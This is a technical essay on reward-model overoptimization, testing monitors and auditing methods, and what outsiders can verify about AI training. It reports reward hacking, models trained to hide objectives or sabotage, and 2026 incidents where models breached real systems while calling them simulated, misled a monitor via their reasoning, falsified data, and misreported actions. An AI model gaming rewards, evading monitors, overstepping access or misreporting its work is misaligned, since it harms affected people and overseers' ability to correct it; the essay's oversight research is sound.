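In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 separate medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini graded the answers (the proxy score), and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the gold score), which cost about 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

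The training log showed no sign of this. The reward on the medical training prompts averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, even though the answers by then consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy called *rubric dropout*, which leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut raises the reward every time. It drops the same criteria for all answers to a prompt, which keeps their scores comparable. If two criteria cover the same thing, dropping each with a probability of one half removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant therefore drops similar criteria together, and it did better still.

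Over steps 400 to 600, dropping half the criteria raised the average gold score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. It hardly changed the medical peak, which was 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without. Stopping the ordinary medical run at step 240 would therefore have given a better result than training to the end with dropout. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, but its average medical gold score was 27.0%, lower than the ordinary run's.

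The proxy in the second study was almost unrelated to correctness. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length as it answered yes-or-no legal questions. On 320 test questions, the average answer grew from 107 to 193 words and citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The model had not necessarily become worse at law. Answers were limited to 256 tokens and were supposed to end with a line that said yes or no. The model filled the space with rewarded text, and the share of answers with a proper final line dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, although the 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself or had run out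 of room.

Their log also contained a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Judging by the test results, its average fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035 while accuracy dropped by 43 points, because the wrong answers disappeared along with the right ones. A gold measure can fail to show a collapse if a missing answer gets the same score as a coin flip would on average.

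In the third case, the reward did include correctness. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent, a model that looks things up before answering. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms: two rewarded overlap with the correct answer and use of the retrieved passages, and three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. The reward rose steadily to about 0.50 at step 1,000, and the agent seemed to search sparingly and rely on its sources. But its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000.

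The run collapsed at step 1,302, with answers so long that the program cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again. It collapsed because the agent could earn points for good behaviour even when its answer was wrong. When reward rises while accuracy falls, Verma first checks each component of the reward separately.

The solution was to multiply the four behavioural terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a perfect one. A wrong answer then gets no reward for looking well researched, but it also avoids the penalties. If nearly all the answers are wrong, the factor removes almost all of the behavioural signal, so Verma recommends it only for tasks where the model already has some success.

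A drop of this size is easy to miss on a small test. One of Verma's early evaluations had 36 questions, and on a test of that size a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is less than one standard error. With 500 questions, the same fall is about 2.6 standard errors.

### Choosing a stopping rule

A KL budget is the easiest limit to apply, because most training programs already estimate the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the strength of the KL penalty did not affect the gold score at a given divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at that divergence, which made the run look better than it was. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

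The weakness of a KL budget is that it doesn't measure what has changed. In an early test on 84 questions, Sahoo and Shenk found that accuracy had fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45, when the logged divergence was only 0.007. Training programs often log the average divergence per token, and 0.007 per token is about 1.5 nats for a 200-token answer. Anyone who takes a budget from a published curve should check whether it is per token or per answer.

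A held-out gold measure detects the decline directly. The trainer saves the model at every check, stops when the gold score has fallen several times in a row, and goes back to the best saved version. In the rubric study, that would have recovered the model from around step 240. However, gold measurements are expensive and noisy. Choosing the best of 30 saved models is also best-of-n selection, with the gold measure as the proxy. If all 30 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors too high, so the trainer should use fresh prompts to get its final score.

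A third approach trains several reward models and treats their scores as less reliable when they disagree. Simply averaging the scores helps if the models make different mistakes. In the best-of-100 example with normal errors, averaging four proxies with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.24, or to 1.97 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many mistakes, such as overrating long answers, and disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Growing disagreement is therefore a good reason to run an extra gold check, but gold checks are still needed when the models agree.

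Trainers can also postpone the peak by updating the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of training, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same, that the distances from each round can be added together, and that every round uses fresh human feedback.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use the policy's internal activations to update part of the reward model without new labels. They report that this raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over ordinary training. But the method treats the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest in each group as the preferred and rejected ones, so it seems unlikely to correct mistakes that the reward model makes consistently.

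Most teams would probably do best to use the gold measure to decide when to stop, with a KL budget from earlier runs as an outer limit. The budget also shows where to concentrate the expensive checks.

### When the gold measure is also a proxy

The gold measure is usually another model's rating, which leaves it open to question. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole gold curve up or down but could not make it fall while the proxy rises. They concede that this does not cover a judge whose errors change as the policy changes. The decline in their study is still credible, because the late answers had visibly turned into templates. A gold curve that keeps rising is weaker evidence of improvement, since the policy may be learning to write answers that both the proxy and the gold judge overrate.

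Research at Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress, is a reason to take this seriously. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and held the results to the standard they expect of people. This took more work than most benchmarks do. The two leading models averaged 65%.

The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore lead on a widely used measure and still fall short of what an employer expects.

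Model judges also tend to favour their own writing. In a large controlled experiment on hiring, language models consistently preferred résumés they had generated to those written by people, even when the content was equally good.

A judge with that preference would be a poor gold measure for a policy from its own family, or for one that has learned to write in its style, because the gold score could keep rising after the answers had begun to get worse. Taking the gold judge from a different family than the training judge, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces the risk that the two share a bias. The gold judge should also come from a different family than the policy. People can then grade a few answers from the start of the run, the apparent peak and the end, without knowing which stage each answer came from. If they rank the three stages differently than the judge did, the gold curve is not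 a reliable basis for deciding when to stop.

Human graders can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. More feedback of the same kind would have rewarded the same trick, but a sensor in the fingers could have exposed it.

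## Testing a monitor before relying on it

A sensor in the robot's fingers would expose the trick only if it worked. A gold judge, the k-hat diagnostic and a privacy audit also have to work to be useful, and a team can test any of these monitors in five steps. The team first checks whether the monitor recovers a known answer, and then whether its reading changes when the property gets worse. Next, it works out how much a clean result proves and how much reuse has weakened the held-out data. Finally, it checks whether the monitor makes the same mistakes as the training signal.

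### Statistical models with known parameters

A *known-answer test* runs the monitor on a case built so that the team knows the target's true value. For statistical models, the standard version is simulation-based calibration, which the supernova researchers used to check their distance estimates. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The analyst draws a true parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and uses the inference program to produce L draws from the posterior. The analyst then counts the draws below the true value and repeats the whole process many times. If the program is correct, every count from 0 to L is equally likely, so a histogram of the counts is flat apart from random variation.

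The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. Posteriors that are too narrow raise the counts at both ends. For example, if every computed posterior is Gaussian with half the correct standard deviation, 41% of the true values fall in the outermost 10% of the posterior (5% in each tail). Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased ones produce a slope.

Testing a program against a single known answer can mislead, as a variation on an example from Talts and colleagues shows. A quantity has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement noise also has variance 1. The true value is 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts the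 truth within half a standard deviation and makes the faulty program look better in this one case.

Simulation-based calibration tests only the computation, not whether the statistical model describes real data. It can also miss errors in the computation. A program that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass, because the true values also come from the prior and the histogram would be flat.

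### Auditing games

Researchers have no prior distribution over language models from which to draw an honest or a dishonest one, so they train a fault into a model and ask investigators who don't know what the fault is to find it. They call this an *auditing game*. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four human teams. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model acquired its hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models. The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 such errors, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. Further training taught it to exploit the errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

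Three of the four teams found the objective. An audit can therefore succeed, but with only four teams, the result is compatible with any success rate between about 19% and 99%. A team also can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI investigators that can start afresh each time. A single agent succeeded at the same audit in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded in 42%.

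The replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues shows how much such results depend on the model. They trained a different base model towards the same objective. Two prompting techniques that had revealed information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original game almost never worked on the new model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's behaviour, with up to ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type,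 nine of the twelve tools gave worse results than chat alone.

Some of this variation comes from side effects of the training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily interpretability tools can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method, after controlling for how often each model displays the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released models that follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Retraining them with another method repaired much of this damage. After the retraining, one tool that reads a model's internal activations recovered the rules better in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

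A planted case should therefore resemble the original model in everything except the planted fault. Even then, a monitor that detects planted faults may miss those that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) studied naturally occurring behaviours. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters. They tested whether three activation-reading tools helped an AI predict the effect of such changes. All three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none helped here. Failing a known-answer test is thus good evidence against a monitor, but passing one is mainly evidence that the monitor can detect similar faults.

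### Damaging the property on purpose

A monitor can recognize an extreme case and still miss a gradual decline. To test its *sensitivity*, a team makes the property worse by known amounts and checks whether the reading follows, as privacy researchers did when they planted errors in a training program. For a language model, Wang and colleagues' method of blending weights offers a way to vary the dose:

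$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{altered}}.$$

Raising q from 0 to 1 moves the model from its original behaviour to the planted one. The planted behaviour may not become more common in proportion to q, so the team has to measure how often it occurs at each setting of q, using cases where the right label is certain.

The test should cover the number that people will use to make decisions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind game at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated auditor held thousands of conversations with the models, and a human researcher then classified all five correctly within two hours. Guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But the auditor's average scores and written summary exposed only one of the three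 saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Averages can hide rare behaviour. If a harmless model averages 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, and a saboteur behaves identically except for scoring 10 in 1% of conversations, the saboteur's average is 2.08. In this game, the harmless models also behaved erratically, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result does not show that the audit would catch one that was.

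A good monitor's score also stays the same when the property it measures has not changed. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested Petri, a program in which one AI invents situations for another and a third scores the result. They measured how often models cheated on impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditing AI a real codebase for inspiration cut the average score in one pairing of auditor and target from 4.8 to 1.3. In another pairing, giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that rise. The scores changed although the audited models did not. Because the score depends on the auditor as well as the model, a team can compare two models only if the auditor's setup stays fixed.

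### How much a clean result proves

Sometimes a monitor finds no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. If one of the 1,000 trials fails, the limit rises to 0.47%.

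The rule holds only if the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit is 3/(sn), so the limit doubles to 0.6% when the monitor misses half the failures. This is one reason to do the known-answer test first.

The trials must also be independent. If a thousand answers consist of ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, there are effectively only 100 trials and the limit is 3%. Finally, the trials must resemble actual use. If the trials left out a kind of question that makes up 5% of real questions, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.3%. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it, and then more trials of the same kind would not help.

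### Reusing held-out data

Each time a team uses a held-out measurement to choose between models, some information about the held-out examples leaks into the next model. The measurement gradually becomes a training signal, even if none of the examples enter the training data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) notes that hiding the test set does not remove the problem.

As an extreme case, suppose 1,000 held-out yes-or-no questions have random answers, so no model can do better than 50% on new ones. Someone submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns only the score of each. The best set scores about 54%. They can do better by flipping every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote over all 100, which scores about 60%. With 1,000 sets, the vote scores about 79%, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. The vote scores this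 well because it combines the small amount of information that each score gives about the answers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse a held-out set many times. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only submit a measurement, such as a model's accuracy, to a program called Thresholdout, which computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results are close, the program confirms only that. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The method relies on differential privacy. Its answers barely depend on any one held-out example, which makes it hard for the analyst to overfit to the held-out set. The number of measurements the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit the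 training data grows no faster than the square of that size.

Recent measurements suggest that ordinary reuse of a test set does much less harm than the voting example did. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 random settings by test accuracy with choosing it by accuracy on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 image collection and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller tasks. Both methods picked the same settings in nearly half the CIFAR-10 runs. The ranking of model designs barely changed.

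This is probably because real models make many of the same mistakes, so comparing them reveals less about individual examples than comparing random guesses does. But Fregonara and colleagues studied one random search at a time, not a team that examines each result before designing the next model. A slightly inflated score can also matter when a release depends on a fixed threshold.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested AI research agents that learned from each result. When the agents saw only scores, their gains on the reused data also appeared on untouched data in all eight tasks. When the agents could read the held-out examples and were told to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on the reused data than on the untouched data. Overfitting seems to depend more on access to the examples and pressure to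 exploit them than on how many times the agents test against the same data.

Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agents only whether each new model beat the best so far. This single bit worked at least as well as the full score, and it allows a guarantee. If N patterns of answers could have led to the chosen model, its accuracy on n held-out examples is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

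of its true accuracy, except with probability δ. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement, at 95% confidence for all seven together.

### Separating the monitor from the training signal

A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each monitor misses 10% of failures and their misses are independent, 1% of failures get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and if the monitors always miss the same failures, the second adds nothing. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor and the judge that supplies the reward. A team can estimate the overlap by running both on the same known failures and counting how many both miss.

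Shared errors can come from common data, as when a proxy and its gold measure are trained on the same human comparisons, or from a shared model. In the sabotage study, researchers trained the saboteurs from the same model that judged how often they committed sabotage. In AuditBench, Claude models wrote the demonstrations used to instil the behaviours, and another Claude model investigated them. An investigator from a different model family might find the behaviours easier or harder to detect.

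A shared assumption can have the same effect. For example, two estimators that both assume Gaussian errors may agree closely and both be wrong. Slater and colleagues reduced one kind of overlap by using three judges from model families other than those of the auditor and the target. The judges agreed moderately well, but agreement alone cannot rule out a common bias.

The safest monitor replaces a judgement with an experiment. Karvonen and colleagues used an AI to propose why a model had behaved as it did, but they took the labels for their tests from rerunning the model on an edited prompt. A poor investigator might propose dull explanations, yet the change in the model's behaviour would still be a fact. (They did use AI judges to filter the cases, so the selection was less independent than the outcomes.)

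### A model trained to admit uncertainty

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to give a definite answer only when it has grounds for one, and otherwise to admit that it does not know. A judge model supplies the reward, and the company wants to use the same judge as its monitor by logging the share of answers the judge flags as bluffs.

For the known-answer test, the team writes reports about invented companies, with a question for each, and deletes the sentence containing the answer from half the reports. Any definite answer to a question about an edited report is a bluff, because the missing fact appears nowhere else. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar test, a text adventure that ends automatically when the player succeeds, so a model that stops and declares the task complete is always wrong. The team collects 200 bluffs, along with 200 correct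 answers from the intact reports. The judge flags 160 of the bluffs and 10 of the correct answers, so it catches about 80% of bluffs of this kind and wrongly flags about 5% of correct answers. This test doesn't measure how well the judge catches bluffs made from memory, such as an invented drug dose. The team should also log how often the model declines to answer when the report is intact, since a model could avoid bluffing by always answering "I'm not sure".

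To test sensitivity, the team mixes bluffs into sound answers in known proportions. Given the judge's error rates, it should flag 5% of answers when there are no bluffs, 12.5% when a tenth are bluffs and 20% when a fifth are. If it does, the team can convert the flagged share into an estimated bluff rate. With 1,000 answers from before a change to the model and 1,000 from after it, random variation could hide a difference of up to about three percentage points in that rate.

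To look for rarer bluffs, the team asks 1,000 new questions, each about a different report with the answer deleted. People check every answer that the judge flags and confirm no bluffs. Allowing for sampling error, the judge might catch only 75% of bluffs, so the upper limit on the bluff rate is 3/(0.75 × 1,000), or 0.4%. If the questions had come from only 50 reports, the cautious limit would use 50 in place of 1,000, which gives 8%.

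Suppose the team had used those 1,000 questions to choose among 30 saved versions of the model. Even with a perfect judge, a version that bluffs on 0.3% of questions has a 5% chance of a clean result. If 30 such versions failed independently, the chance that at least one looked clean would be 78%. Versions from one training run tend to fail on the same questions, so the real chance is lower, but the team cannot rely on that. To allow for a choice among k versions fixed in advance, the team can replace 3/n with (3 + ln k)/n, which gives a limit of 0.64% for 30 versions, or 0.85% after allowing for the judge's misses. Testing the chosen version once on 1,000 fresh questions would restore the 0.4% limit.

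But the judge also supplied the reward, and the 80% detection rate was measured on bluffs collected before training. The model may since have learned to write "Records vary, but the company dates from 1987", which the judge accepts as an admission of uncertainty although the year is invented. The team should repeat the known-answer test on bluffs from the trained model and add a check that doesn't use the judge. If every question asks for a year, a simple program can search the answers for one. On intact reports, the team can change the year and see whether the answer changes with it. If the program finds no years in the answers to 1,000 fresh questions with the relevant sentence deleted, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the model invents a year in at most 0.3% of such cases. This result wouldn't cover other inventions, such as drug doses, which would need new trials with their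 own known answers.

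## What people outside the training run can verify

The team in the last example could test its judge because it had the judge, the training records and the model from before training. A regulator, customer or outside evaluator often has only the finished model and what the developer has published, and may care about a property the developer never measured. An *oversight gap* is a way the target can fail without any monitor in use detecting it. In 2026, such gaps arose because outsiders lacked access to the training run, because tests did not resemble real use, and because failures came to light long after they happened.

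### What the finished model reveals

Outsiders can sometimes measure a property that the developer overlooked. In the summer of 2026, while investigating security incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic identified a fault it had not tracked closely before. It calls the fault *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The company wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke the fault and had another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, and the two newest averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. An outside evaluator who could read the models' reasoning could have run a similar test months or years earlier.

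Such a test doesn't show where the fault came from. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second, trained without these tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Nobody could have learned about the omitted tasks by examining Mythos 5.

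Training records also contain behaviour too rare to find by testing. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. If the behaviour were equally rare in the finished model, an outsider would need about 12,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Published descriptions of training are often too general to help with verification. Even if a developer truthfully states that training was "KL-regularized", readers don't know which estimator the code used or whether it was in the loss or the reward. Some of those choices apply no penalty on average, and others push the model in the wrong direction. Someone with both the original and the final model can estimate the divergence between them, but not how much the penalty reduced it.

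OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, mentions reinforcement learning in its short section on training but doesn't describe the reward there. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions, and that it is "fairly confident" no significant grading acted directly on the model's chain of thought. Only someone with the reward code and training records could verify the claim about grading. Verification matters here because Astra became better at controlling its own reasoning text during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not yet know why.

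Developers sometimes volunteer information about their training runs. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that grading pressure had reached the chain of thought and that a production run had trained directly on misaligned behaviour, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Tests that stand in for use

The security incidents that led Anthropic to study biased reasoning show how a test can differ from the situation it is meant to represent. Four Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked the model to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic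 and a testing partner.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

When Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July, it largely took that reasoning at face value and described them as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with edited evidence. The model acted much the same when the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

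Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. The new test therefore compares how models act when they suspect a simulation, and is much weaker evidence of how they would treat systems they believed were real.

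The incident also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's offline monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about half when the reasoning was removed. The repeated statements in the reasoning that nothing was real had misled the monitor too.

Outside evaluators can help by running different tests. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target in a set of very hard hacking problems. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on it, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not establish that Astra would behave well elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute then built its own simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.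 The institute does not yet know how far Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake affected these results.

Short access limits what outside evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. But Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Given this awareness and the short access, Apollo judged that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

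Even a comparison on realistic tasks depends on how well the monitor detects misbehaviour in each model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, where Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in other tests. If the monitor caught every serious case from Sol but only 47% of those from Astra, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A gap that large may be unlikely, but readers can't rule it out without the monitor's detection rate for each model.

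### Failures that surface late

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a police site, where the model filled in a form saying it might have information. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The tip did little harm, but not because of anything on Anthropic's side.

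Anthropic took longer to find one of the hacking incidents, which happened in January and went undiscovered until August. The company had already searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, but it had missed a set that should have been included. Staff found that set while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, so preparing for an outside investigation led to the discovery before the investigators had started work. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as severe.

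Faster detection requires monitoring while the model is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI has a similar system for internal use of Astra. These monitors shorten the delay only for behaviour they detect.

Published evaluations can also contain errors for weeks before the developer corrects them. Six days after releasing Astra's system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests' limitations. On September 22, it corrected the health scores because the original tests had been misconfigured. A dated log at the top of the card lists both changes. Without that log, a customer who relied on the first version would have had no reason to look again.

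### A release that internal tests stopped

Internal monitoring can change what a company does. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI gave up the release of a more capable model, so the tests must have been more than a formality.

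OpenAI disclosed that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had and had not taken. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Prokerala, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

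The statement doesn't include failure rates, the number of trials or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, whether a competitor's released model would have failed too, or whether OpenAI will hold its next model to the same standard. Companies usually publish system cards for models they release, so detailed results are mostly available for models that passed. Detailed results from models that failed would be more useful for judging whether the tests work.

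### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of the training objective. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on their training methods and main design choices, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model have no matching right, because the Act's separate list of information for them leaves this item out.

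The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, includes a standard form for the documentation. For the most capable models, signatories also send the AI Office a report on risks and evaluations, and normally have to involve independent evaluators. The code calls for evaluations whose results hold outside the test setting, a quality that Anthropic's audits lacked. But a developer can fill in the form without estimating how far what it optimized is from what it wanted.

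California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They don't have to describe the training objective. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents are mostly defined by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a false tip in a spam folder probably wouldn't qualify. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident, and the 15-day deadline would not have shortened that time because it starts at discovery.

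Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the labs. An evaluator with access to the reward code and training logs could check which KL estimator the program used, or notice that a set of training tasks had disappeared. Permanent access would also make failures easier to find early. It would help less with tests that don't resemble real use, unless the evaluators brought their own.

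METR's agreement with Anthropic is a limited example of such access. Anthropic gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. But it covers incidents that had already happened, and it depended on Anthropic's consent.

### A minimal disclosure

Developers could make their claims much easier to check by stating five things about each property they claim to have trained for. The table applies this to an imaginary chatbot that gives medical advice:

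| Item | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Safe, helpful answers | Answers that physicians would approve as accurate and complete |
| Training signal | Human feedback with KL regularization | A reward model's score minus 0.05 times the K1 estimate, both in the reward |
| Relation | Not stated | The score is a proxy, neither equal to physicians' approval nor a bound on it |
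| Estimated gap | Not stated | On 500 fresh questions, the reward model approved 72% of answers and physicians 58% |
| Monitors and their tests | Extensive evaluation | A judge from another model family, kept out of the reward, that catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers; used to choose among 30 saved versions |

A hospital could check the developer's 58% approval figure without the developer's help by having its own physicians grade 200 answers. If they approved only 40%, sampling error would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Either the developer's figure would be wrong or the hospital's questions would differ from the developer's, and the hospital needs to know in both cases. The hospital could not check the training signal, but an inspector with access to the code could do so by running it on a model small enough to enumerate.

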